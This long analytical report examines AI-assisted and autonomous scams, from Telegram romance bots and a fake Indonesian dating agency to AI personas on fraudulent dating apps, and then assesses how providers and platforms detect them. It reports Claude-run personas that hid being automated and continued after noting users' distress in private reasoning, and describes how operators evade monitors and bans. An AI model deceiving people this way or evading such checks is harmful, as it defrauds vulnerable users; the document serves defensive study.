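Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot whose makers marketed it for romance scams. It gave access to several AI models, including Claude, which the makers advertised as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model. In the published example, a user asks the bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The scammer got wording from the bot and handled the conversation with the victim, which makes this assisted operation, at least in the hook and the line. The bot also offered replies for other stages of a scam, but there is no account of anyone using it to collect money.

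The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. These were customers, not victims, and some may have been curious or may never have chosen Claude. Assisted operation can still reach many people. If a tenth of the users were scammers and each was writing to ten targets, the bot would have assisted in 10,000 conversations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fake law firms that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud and offered to recover it for a fee. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, invented at least six firms and also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims. A person was therefore relaying messages between ChatGPT and the victim,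 including the instructions for paying in cryptocurrency.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around the Cambodian border city of Poipet in which people also did the chatting. Its members moved between romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to advertise "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and visas included. Some kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

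What a target sees can be a poor guide to automation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a gang that sent bulk text messages inviting people to WhatsApp groups. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so it was closer to a script than a live exchange, but a target could easily have mistaken it for AI agents talking among themselves. The case is also a reason for caution about HUMAN's inference that many of its dating-app contacts were automated.

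### The fake dating agency

The agency, "Klub Romantis", targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer involved in the scam.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what sort of woman and relationship the man wanted and then sent him to Telegram. Nothing suggests that a person approved these replies, so the chatbot's part of the hook was autonomous. It sorted the people who responded and moved them to another app, as compound workers do. However, the men were choosing from a menu, which is easy to automate, and a much simpler program could have handled most of the conversation.

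The operation was semi-automated on Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT operated alongside software connected to the API. The receptionist became more romantic and sexually explicit, then invited the target to join a dating platform. It is unclear what share of the messages the software sent.

A "mentor" then took over and pressed the victim to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented further fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill". Mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, and the gang's status reports listed the staff assigned to each victim and the amount the gang hoped to take. People therefore ran the sinker stage with AI assistance. Insiders described a similar division of labour to Gressel and colleagues, in which scammers introduced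 software at the hook stage but left the sinker to people.

One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a nonexistent data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200. The gang evidently thought it worthwhile to have people pursue payments of this size, which are far smaller than the losses in a typical romance-investment scam.

The gang's total takings are uncertain. OpenAI writes that the gang was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the main evidence is what the scammers typed. Their text suggests they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. Many of those targets may never have paid, and workers reporting to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate.

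### The fake dating apps

The news story about 4,700 AI personas left open whether people approved the messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source for that story, answers the question. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run the personas on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

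That is about 117 messages a minute, day and night. The volume alone doesn't prove autonomy, because about 117 workers could match it if each sent a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day. The company division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues described had more than twice as many staff. The system's design is better evidence of autonomy. Its instructions barred the personas from admitting they were automated and required them to deflect requests for video calls. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

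The studio also recruited real people as gig workers and showed their profiles in the same feed, with about one worker for every three AI personas. The workers made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince doubters that the apps were genuine. Their conversations were semi-automated, unlike the autonomous ones with the AI personas. A second AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one, which stopped Claude from sending its own.

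Users had a limited quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. Because they paid to continue the conversation, the studio didn't need to talk them into moving their savings to an investment site, the stage that insiders considered too delicate for software. The scheme in which "Lisa" sent people to a legitimate trading platform for a commission also avoided that stage. Both cases show that it is risky to rely on the sinker being hard to automate, because an operator who can't automate a conventional romance scam can make money from a different kind that doesn't need one.

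A user who matched only with AI personas and then bought coins would have gone from first contact to payment without hearing from a person. With 25,000 users, this probably happened many times. But Anthropic does not trace any individual user to a purchase or say how much users spent. The operation also still needed people to build the apps, recruit the gig workers and appear on camera.

The conversations were probably much less intense than those in a romance-investment scam. On average, each user exchanged at most about 94 messages with the personas in two weeks, or fewer than seven a day, possibly spread over several personas. Some users must have written far more. Even so, the case is much better evidence that agents can deceive many people at once than that one agent can keep a victim's trust for months.

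It also confirms a weakness that Squire found in the marketplace simulation. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges investigators sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its private reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued as the persona.

### Automation away from the victim

The dating apps are the only case in the scams section of Anthropic's September report, but other sections describe thefts in which agents did more of the work. One affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operator, known as frkoo, ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. These crimes can give scammers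 names and bank details, but the agents attacked computers and didn't have to win anyone's trust.

Experiments have barely tested whether agents can set up the infrastructure for a scam, but a group of suspected Russian spies provides better evidence. Its AI workflows registered internet domains, set up the servers behind them, sent phishing emails and checked which ones had worked. The human operator mainly stepped in to revise the instructions. The group was capable, though, and wanted passwords rather than money. A fake investment site would be harder to run because it would have to stay up for weeks despite complaints from its victims.

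Anthropic wrote in 2025 that criminals were creating "an end-to-end fraud supply chain". It based this on four separate cases: a tool for profiling the owners of stolen data, a card shop, the Telegram romance bot and a service selling synthetic identities. Together they covered most of what a fraudster needs, but no single agent linked them.

INTERPOL makes a broader claim in its 2026 assessment of financial fraud, which according to Zawya holds that agentic AI can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". This is a claim about capability, and the mention of ransoms suggests extortion more than persuasion. It would fit a case reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which one criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write them tailored ransom notes. The agent searched for weak points, broke into networks and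 helped to decide how much to demand, but the criminal directed it. A blackmail victim also knows that they are dealing with a criminal, whereas a scam agent must keep the victim from finding out.

### Losses that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most quoted official figure, $893,346,472 in losses from AI-related complaints. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the total could include losses to a fake investment firm that boasted of AI-powered trading, or losses reported by a victim who mentioned asking ChatGPT whether an offer was genuine.

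| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
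| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money lost. The FBI says criminals use AI in these scams to generate thousands of different conversations, but also to fake videos of celebrities and chief executives. A fake video can attract victims whom human workers then handle from start to finish. In employment fraud, the FBI's examples are job applicants who deceive employers by disguising their voices in online interviews, often to get into a company's network.

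The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. Its categories add up to 13,496 complaints, and the report does not give the type of crime for the other 8,868.

The gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams would look the same if most investment scammers had used no AI. It therefore doesn't demonstrate, as the FBI argues it does, that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Working out how much of the gap comes from AI that victims missed would take evidence from outside the complaints, such as the gangs' own records.

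Reports of fraud involving AI have risen steeply in Britain, from a low base. According to the City of London Police, victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, quotes an increase of 370% from the same annual assessment. The two published counts give an increase of 395%, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

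The published statistics cover reports in which AI "has been actively identified as an enabler to the fraud". Investment fraud again makes up the largest share, and many victims described AI-generated videos of public figures. Other reports involved cloned voices, altered images, fake websites or chatbots. The statistics don't distinguish between chatbots that answered victims on their own and chatbots that scammers consulted.

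Part of the rise may come from greater awareness. The number of reports depends on how many frauds use AI and on what share of victims notice and mention it. If both had slightly more than doubled, reports would have risen almost fivefold. AI can also contribute to a fraud without the scammer using it. RUSI describes how ChatGPT included copycat shopping sites in its answers to people looking for a shoe brand. A customer who lost money that way could reasonably name AI as a factor.

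Neither country's figure counts autonomous agents, and better agents might lower both because fewer victims would notice the AI. Only one of the 22 volunteers in the week-long texting trial worked out unaided that a partner was a chatbot. If victims of real scams were equally unsuspecting, 100 people cheated by such an agent would produce only four or five reports that mentioned AI. Scams that used clumsy AI-generated celebrity videos would show up far more in the statistics.

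### Which operations go unseen

Providers have better information than victims, but only about accounts they have caught misusing their own models, which are unlikely to be a fair sample. Gangs that use a chatbot as an assistant often give themselves away, because they use it for office work as well as for their messages. OpenAI reports isolated cases in which users told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers in Cambodia, once while asking for tax advice. Providers learn much less from an agent with an innocent-looking system prompt. The dating-app prompt read like that of an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside any conversation. Anthropic could probably describe the business in detail only because the studio had also used Claude to build it.

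This makes autonomous operations easier to miss, but they are also more likely to be chosen for publication. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A worker who translates text messages all day is unlikely to be the subject of a case study. We therefore can't use these reports to calculate what share of scams are autonomous or to identify a trend. The dating apps were already running on their own in April 2026, yet July news from Cambodia described a gang recruiting chatters.

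The same problem affects a more hopeful statistic. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI can recognise attempts to identify scams fairly easily, since people paste in a suspicious message and ask about it. Its estimate of use by scammers presumably includes only scams that it detected or could estimate from those it detected, so the real ratio may be less favourable.

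Providers also see little of what happens to the money. They can read a demand for payment that a scammer pasted in, but they usually can't see the bank transfer, and they lose sight of the operation once they ban the scammer. OpenAI had to rely largely on the scammers' own words to estimate the harm in both of its Cambodian cases in February and the one in July.

Open-weight models, which operators can run without any provider seeing, are the largest gap. Operations other than scams already use models this way. Anthropic banned a developer who had used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI says the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone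 ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used locally run models.

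## What a model provider can detect

When a scam operator uses a hosted model, the provider receives the operator's instructions and both sides of the conversation, because the model can't answer a victim without the victim's messages. But scams are hard to distinguish from the many harmless conversations that look much the same.

### What passes through the provider

A provider can learn even more from an agent that keeps notes on its victim, because those notes have to go through the model too. In the week-long texting trial, Gressel and colleagues gave the model a persona, the day's agenda, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. Anyone reading one of those requests could have worked out who the agent was pretending to be and how the friendship had developed. Scam workers who use a chatbot as an assistant usually send less at a time, though some paste in a victim's whole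 chat history.

The provider also knows an account's payment method, login locations and number of simultaneous conversations, but these clues can mislead. Of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues, 30 described instructions to reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep the text of their conversations, so investigators can't read it later.

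The provider rarely learns who the victim is or whether they paid. This makes detectors hard to improve, because the provider usually can't confirm which suspicious conversations were scams.

### Filters that read one message at a time

AI companies offer developers moderation filters, which label text as harmful or harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days of the hook and line stages at 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scams, e-commerce scams in which the scammer pretends to have overpaid and asks for the difference back, and ordinary chats.

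The filters scored each message separately. If any message set off a filter, the researchers counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0%, all for the wrong reason | 18.8%, all for the wrong reason | 1.6%, all for the wrong reason |
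| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The tax scams used threats and urgent demands, which a filter can recognise in a single message. The romance dialogues consisted of compliments, questions and stories about the persona's life, any of which an honest friend might send. They amount to a scam only in combination, when a stranger with an invented past becomes affectionate very quickly and starts to mention investing. A filter that checks each message separately can't detect that combination.

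OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance dialogues, but in one case it flagged a friendly remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. A human reviewer who opened those 47 dialogues might still have noticed the scam, but that would have been luck, since a filter has many chances to misfire in a dialogue of 210 to 350 turns.

Gressel and colleagues found that the filters detected 0.0% of romance scams, but this is limited evidence of what model providers can detect. The OpenAI and Google tools look for toxic language, not fraud, and also missed the tax scams. All three filters are products for outside developers and may differ from the tools providers use internally to decide which accounts to investigate. The test dialogues also ended before the scammer asked for money.

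No newer filter appears to have been tested on romance scams, although Gressel and colleagues put their dialogues online. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested filters on computer code written by LLMs that contained links to scam sites. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 caught at most 0.7% of the malicious code from any model. OpenAI's filter caught none of 3,452 examples and Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. A malicious link can look like any other link, so these results are weak evidence of how the filters would handle a conversation.

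### Reading the whole conversation

A detector does much better if it keeps a memory of the conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one that waits for three messages, then has an LLM summarise the conversation, compare the sender's claimed identity with their apparent one, and rate the threat. A further step uses the summary and the latest messages to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. The system updates its summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high.

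The researchers tested it and simpler methods on 83 real romance frauds, half of which had at least 469 messages, and on a mixed set of 128 scams and 150 innocent conversations.

| What the detector read | Romance frauds caught | Mixed scams caught | Innocent conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 7.1% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| The last six messages | 48.2% | 60.9% | 0% |
| The whole transcript at once | 97.6% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
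| A running summary and recent messages | 100% | 98.4% | 2.7% |

Giving an ordinary LLM the whole transcript worked almost as well as using the full system, so most of the improvement came from having the earlier messages, which a provider often has already. The full system also flagged half of the romance frauds by the sixth turn, long before most scammers would mention money.

But it is much easier to flag romance scams early when the test includes no genuine courtships. The romance collection contained only frauds, with scammers posing as celebrities, military officers, oil workers and others. Adnan and colleagues also wrote 76 innocent conversations that resembled scams, and the system wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%). It did worst on wrong-number messages, flagging two of ten. The other conversations involved situations such as recruiting, bank alerts, family emergencies and haggling,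 but there was no category for dating. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly flag two people getting to know each other online.

The system was also designed for people who receive messages, not for model providers. A provider could see the operator's instructions, which recipients can't, but at its scale even a 2.7% false-alarm rate would produce more cases than it could handle.

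Predicting when a scammer is about to ask for money is harder than recognising a scammer. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 11,573 conversations from victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, a U.S. consumer organisation. They had models score how close each conversation was to its final stage, in which the scammer tries to obtain money or information. They measured how often a model scored a turn near that stage higher than an earlier one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

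A simple program that only counted turns scored 77.6%. Four general-purpose LLMs did worse, at 63.3% to 69.9%. BERT, a small and much older language model that the researchers had trained on these conversations, scored highest, at 83.4%. With a 10% false alarm rate, its first warning came an average of 1.5 turns before the final stage. The LLMs were not the latest ones, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a provider would need to train a detector for this task instead of asking a chatbot whether a conversation looks dangerous.

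*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested whether models would step in during a live conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, intervened in 58 of 240 scams (24%), and in 50 of those it did so before the scammer made an unsafe request. It wrongly flagged 19 of 60 legitimate conversations (32%), so it was no better than chance at telling scams from legitimate conversations. Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, never intervened.

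Training data is a further problem. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) trains small models to score the risk of a conversation from 0 to 10 as it grows. One LLM wrote the conversations, and another supplied the scores treated as correct. A model could learn to match the second LLM's scores perfectly without learning how real scams develop.

The scammer's own messages may also lack the pattern that Gressel and colleagues want detectors to look for, which is rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. *Victim as a Service* notes that scammers often never ask for money, but entice the victim into asking whether they can invest. A detector should therefore read the victim's messages as well. Even then, it may miss the turn to money when the scammer hands the victim over to a senior colleague.

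### A cheaper monitor inside the model

Having a second LLM check every message costs money and slows the service. A provider can instead use a *probe*, a small program that reads the numerical activity inside the model as it processes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise hacking, using more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work.

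The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the Kimi K3 model to read the text. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra graphics processor.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test for scams. A probe for fraud would need many labelled examples, which providers lack because they seldom learn how conversations ended. It might also work less well when the model shows no sign of having detected a scam, as happened with Nemotron and Qwen in Squire's marketplace simulation. Providers could perhaps train the probe to detect high-pressure sales tactics, but honest sellers use those too.

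### Comparing conversations and linking accounts

A conversation that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious alongside a hundred others from the same account. A provider could group conversations by account, then extract what each persona claims about itself and where it tries to lead the other person. If an account tells 300 people in a week that its persona runs a beauty business and is falling for them, and directs them all to the same trading site, it is almost certainly running a scam. The shared site is a more useful clue than the repeated persona, because a legitimate companion app may also use one persona with thousands of customers.

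No published study appears to measure how well this works against scam agents. Yu, Guo and colleagues provide indirect support in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (2026). They adapted methods that payment companies use and found that patterns across several turns were the most useful signals for detecting attacks on AI agents. However, the attacks were simulated, and the researchers designed several of the signals to match the attack patterns they tested. They also looked for patterns within a session, not across many victims.

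Anthropic already assesses accounts as a whole when it investigates hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that combines evidence about the user, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. It draws on activity across Anthropic's chatbot, coding tool and API. The score adds these components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly even with no known victim. The same approach would suit fraud, where a provider rarely has proof that anyone lost money. But Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts in the analysis, so the results can't show how many offenders it missed or how many innocent users would score highly.

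Operators can spread their work over many accounts, leaving too few conversations in each to compare. The studio behind the fake dating apps obtained access through resellers and used what Anthropic calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations". Providers also need to link accounts. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for technical details that accounts share, and tries to attribute a whole group to one organisation before acting. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity, and bans those who don't.

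General measures against account abuse can catch scammers even if nobody has recognised the scam. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like the dating studio's this way. But an operator with a properly registered account would not trigger those measures. And if a provider bans an account only for breaking access rules, it may never discover the victims or have anything useful to tell the other companies involved.

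### How providers find scammers and what they do next

In published reports, model providers describe finding misuse through automated flags, investigators' work and outside tips. OpenAI began investigating the network around Poipet after a lead from WhatsApp. In another case, a gang's bulk text messages reached one of OpenAI's investigators, so the company could see the scam from the target's side. Anthropic found the 832 hacking accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team, but it doesn't explain how it first noticed the dating apps.

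Tips are valuable because they contain information a model provider can't see itself. A messaging service may know that users have reported an account for fraud, while the model provider can see what the account's owner has asked for help with. Together they can confirm a suspicion that neither could confirm alone.

After identifying an operation, providers ban its accounts and use what they learned to look for others. They also share their findings. OpenAI shared signs of the Poipet network's activity with other companies and the authorities. Anthropic notified the other AI developers whose models the dating studio had used, and gave Apple and Google details of the publishers behind the apps and how they had evaded app-store review.

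Bans often cause only a short interruption. OpenAI reports that scam centres typically try to start again after changing some of their behaviour. In a case unrelated to scams, an operator whose accounts Anthropic had banned was back within days. Victims may not learn about a ban. When WhatsApp removed one gang's investment groups, the gang told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. A model provider is less able to correct such a story because it usually cannot contact the victims.

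The case reports don't give the figures needed to judge how well any of this works, such as what share of scam accounts the companies find, how long those accounts operate before being found, and how many honest customers lose access by mistake.

### Models that the provider doesn't host

The most serious objection to relying on providers is that scammers can run open-weight models privately. They then have no account to ban and can leave out any filter the developer recommends. The medium-sized open-weight models in *Cheap Date?* could run romance scams, so losing access to the best commercial models might not hinder a gang much.

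In 2024 and 2025, though, the insiders' gangs relied on ChatGPT. Managers, fearing government surveillance, told workers to avoid Chinese models. That fear is a reason to avoid a Chinese company's online service, but a downloaded model doesn't need to send anything back to its developer. If managers realize this, they may stop avoiding Chinese models.

Stricter monitoring could speed up scammers' move to open-weight models. Anthropic describes a reseller serving biology researchers that redirected requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models. A scam gang could do the same, though it would need computers powerful enough to run an open-weight model. A company that hosted the model for the gang would receive the conversations and could run the same checks as any other provider, but a company that only rented it bare machines would normally see much less.

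Provider monitoring is therefore likely to work better against people who use a model to help them run scams than against autonomous agents. A worker who pastes messages into ChatGPT may have no practical alternative, whereas a gang with the engineers to build an agent can probably also run its own model. The dating-app studio is an exception, but Anthropic could discover it only because it used Claude, so the case doesn't show how many similar businesses run their own models.

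Even operators who stay with hosted models can split the work among several providers, so that each sees only part of the scheme. The dating studio used Claude for the personas' messages but other models for the pictures and for the replies suggested to its workers. A request for a flattering portrait is not suspicious by itself. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the groups it banned were increasingly using several models.

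### Honest products that look the same, and the cost to privacy

Companion apps are supposed to be affectionate, remember personal details and keep people talking, and sales agents are supposed to overcome hesitation and obtain payment. A provider that banned every account with these features would remove many legitimate businesses. The dating apps falsely claimed that the personas were real people in their marketing, not in the conversations. Providers could therefore check how large customers describe their products to the public, which would be more reliable than trying to infer deception from the chat. This would do little about a small operator who has no public product.

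To look for romance scams, a provider also has to examine some of people's most private conversations. Gressel and colleagues used artificial dialogues because their ethical rules did not allow them to send real ones to outside companies. But a scammer who uses a hosted model sends the victim's messages to such a company without asking the victim. The provider must then either examine the messages without the victim's consent or let the scam continue.

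A model provider can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by having software check conversations first and keeping only a risk score for those that seem harmless. A person would still need to read some of the text before the provider bans a customer, because the software makes mistakes. Deleting everything immediately protects privacy better but prevents investigators from comparing this week's conversations with last month's.

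Adnan and colleagues prefer not to share the conversation with AI companies because those companies can change their rules on storing data. Their detector uses open-weight models that someone could run privately for the recipient. This protects the recipient's privacy, but a detector that reads only one person's messages can't show whether the same suitor is writing to 300 other people.

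## What messaging services and marketplaces can detect

A scammer who runs an open-weight model privately can hide the conversation from model providers, but still needs accounts on the services that the targets use. Messaging services and marketplaces can look for those accounts without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

### Signals that don't depend on the wording

The simplest signals come from the account itself. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a test in which Facebook warns users about friend requests from accounts that share few friends with them or list a different country. The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* adds a recent joining date as a third sign. An old colleague who has moved abroad and just joined Facebook could match all three,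 so these signs justify a warning but not a ban.

A service can also link accounts that use the same phone or internet connection. The phone farms described in the Prince Group indictment ran about 60 accounts per phone, which no ordinary user does. An operator can put fewer accounts on each phone, but then has to buy more phones.

Scammers also write to many strangers, most of whom never answer. They often ask those who do answer to switch to another app early in the conversation. In about a third of the conversations in *Victim as a Service*, the scammer tried to move to an encrypted messenger, partly to seem more trustworthy and partly to escape the first platform's fraud detection. But people who meet on a dating app also swap numbers, so an early move is only weak evidence of a scam by itself.

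Photographs and payment details can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. If the same face appears on 40 profiles under different names, at least 39 of them are probably fake. When a victim reports a payment handle, a marketplace can find every other listing that uses it.

### What encryption hides

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The service still has to deliver it, so it usually knows which account wrote to which, and when. The table shows which signals remain visible to the service despite encryption and how they would probably change if an agent replaced a human worker.

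| Signal | Can the service still see it under encryption? | Likely change with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account age, country and registration | Yes | None, because an agent needs accounts too |
| Shared phones or connections | Yes | None |
| Messages to many strangers, few replies | Usually | More strangers in total, but perhaps more replies |
| Early move to another app | Only as a chat that stops, unless someone reports it | None |
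| Reused photographs | Often for profile pictures, not for pictures in the chat | Weaker, because software can make a new face for every profile |
| Payment handles | Only if someone reports them | None |
| Timing and number of parallel chats | Usually | Large, unless the operator disguises it |
| Wording | No, though software on the user's own device can read it | More varied |

Account signals are the easiest for the service to see and the hardest for a scammer to change. The wording of messages is the least useful signal, because encryption hides it from the service and a language model can easily change it.

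### Timing and parallel conversations

Researchers have studied the timing of automated accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of its agents run on software called OpenClaw, which by default triggers a post every 30 minutes, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses this rhythm to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents that a person has prompted, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 means the account posts regularly, which suggests an agent on its own schedule, while a ratio above 1 suggests that a person repeatedly intervenes.

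*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this timing test works for busy accounts. Of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of its study, 99 were irregular, with a ratio of at least 0.7. Part of the difference from *The Moltbook Illusion* may be that it counted only posts, while *Form Without Function* also included comments, which agents often write in response to something. The accounts were still recognizable by their speed. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. *Autoreflection* (2026) concludes that very regular timing can prove automation, but that an account with irregular timing may still be automated.

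A scam agent's message timing would probably look irregular even if the agent did nothing to disguise it, because it mostly replies to victims and its timing depends on when they write. If many people write to it independently at random moments and it answers each after a similar delay, the ratio is about 1, close to the level that *The Moltbook Illusion* treats as a sign of human involvement. The Moltbook agents also had no reason to hide, whereas the agent in Gressel and colleagues' texting trial deliberately waited before it sent a message.

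Hours of activity have a similar weakness. An account that replies at any time of night may belong to an agent or to a gang working in shifts. An operator could limit the agent to normal hours, but it would then lose some of the constant availability that probably helped it win trust in the trial.

Holding many conversations at once is harder to disguise cheaply. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs 45 seconds for a 30-word message, so an account that sends ten different messages of that length within a minute isn't typing them by hand. A worker pasting from a script could send messages that fast, but the messages would repeat. To avoid this signal, the operator has to spread the conversations over more accounts, which each cost money and can attract complaints.

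Signals based on volume may also weaken for reasons unrelated to agents. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reports Meta's view that scam groups are moving away from high-volume romance and cryptocurrency schemes and towards targeting wealthy people, or people in positions of trust, by posing as regulators, lawyers or police. A gang that messages 50 selected people is much harder to detect by volume than one that messages 50,000.

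### Why matching the text fails

Spam filters have traditionally relied on repetition, because a service that recognises one copy of a fraudulent message can block the others. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* shows that little of this repetition remains in scams that begin with a conversation. It uses 175,430 message exchanges extracted from screenshots posted in four scam-related Reddit forums between June 2020 and December 2025.

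Some campaigns used templates, such as fake delivery notices that asked for a corrected address and were nearly identical apart from the courier's name. But highly templated campaigns made up less than 5% of the messages, so a filter looking for copies of known messages would miss most scam messages. The researchers describe the rest as similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. That group seems to be whatever was left after they set aside the templated campaigns, so its size doesn't mean that 95% of scam messages resemble one another.

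Romance and wrong-number scams vary because each conversation follows the victim's replies. This was true when people did all the typing, so the variation doesn't necessarily come from LLMs, and the study can't distinguish human text from machine text. Agents could make these scams harder to detect by also varying the opening message, which until now has been the most repetitive part of a wrong-number scam.

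A service could compare the meanings of messages instead of their wording, but many scams begin with an ordinary message. "Hi Anna, are we still on for Saturday?" means the same thing whether the sender is a scammer or has mistyped a friend's number. The researchers also asked four language models whether each exchange was a scam, and the models misjudged wrong-number scams more often than any other category.

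| Model | Scams missed | Innocent chats wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | Relatively few |
| Mistral Fraud, a model trained to detect fraud | Relatively few | 60.2% |

These error rates are only a rough guide. The innocent chats came from a collection of conversations about set topics, which aren't much like the messages people get from strangers. Some of the "scams" may have been genuine messages, because people often post in these forums to ask whether something is a scam. GPT-5 is also an old model now.

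### A simulated social network with a fraud gang

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested platform defences on a simulated social network with public posts and private messages. LLMs played all the participants, 100 ordinary users and ten scammers. The researchers instructed the scammers to get as many users as possible to send money. The scammers started with posts based on 28 types of fraud, including fake investments, fake charities and romance scams, and could plan together in private.

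The most successful scammers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, and defrauded 41% of the users. When the researchers stopped them from coordinating privately, the figure fell to 17%. By working together, the scammers could praise one another's posts and approach the same target from several accounts. In the DeepSeek-R1 run, 41% of the users heard privately from at least two scammers.

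Longer conversations also led to more payments. DeepSeek-R1 got money in 10.8% of private conversations when they were limited to five rounds and in 60.2% when the limit was 40, probably partly because a longer limit gives a scammer more chances to ask. Posting more often helped DeepSeek-R1 by keeping its posts near the top of people's feeds, but one Qwen model posted even more and defrauded only 2% of the users.

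How easily the simulated users could be fooled mattered at least as much. Another DeepSeek model, V3, defrauded 11% of users when they ran on a medium-sized Qwen model, but only 1% when they also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many real people would pay.

The researchers then tried three defences against scammers running on DeepSeek-V3.

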